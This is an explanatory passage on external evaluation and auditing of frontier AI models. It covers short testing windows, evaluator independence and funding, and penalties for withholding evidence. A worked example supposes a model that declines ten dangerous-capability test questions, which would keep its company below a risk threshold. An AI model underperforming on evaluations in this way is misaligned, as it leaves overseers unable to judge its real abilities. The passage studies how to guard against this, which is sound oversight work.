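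Hazardous details need stricter handling. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing those that aren't central to the result and showing the others only to evaluators with strong security. Brundage and colleagues would let some members of an audit team read the most sensitive material while on the company's premises. The invented company could have two cleared biologists attest that its 200 questions test what it says they test.

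### Short testing windows

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to the models for only a week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to write new tests, adapt the software around the model or repeat a failed run. A clean result after a week is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than a clean result after a month.

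The obvious remedy is to give evaluators the 20 business days in the Code, but a longer window can delay a release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators test a version customers never get. They could start with an early version and repeat a small set of tests on the final one. Embedded evaluators can start even earlier, provided the company tells them what it is training.

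Time also limits organisational audits. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach initially had two days on OpenAI's premises and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit that relies on AI agents needs people to recheck a sample of the findings, which takes more time.

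### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they examine. Yet Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has business to protect. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

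METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR therefore still depends on developers. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and an evaluator without access has little to report.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and its auditor, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also recommend an independent body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees financial auditors.

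They would also penalise companies for refusing access. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume it is unfavourable, as financial auditors may when a client limits what they can see. Suppose the invented company refuses to let anyone test the ten questions its model declined to answer. The auditor would count all ten as right, raising the score to 134 out of 200, or 67 per cent, and the company could no longer claim to be below its threshold.
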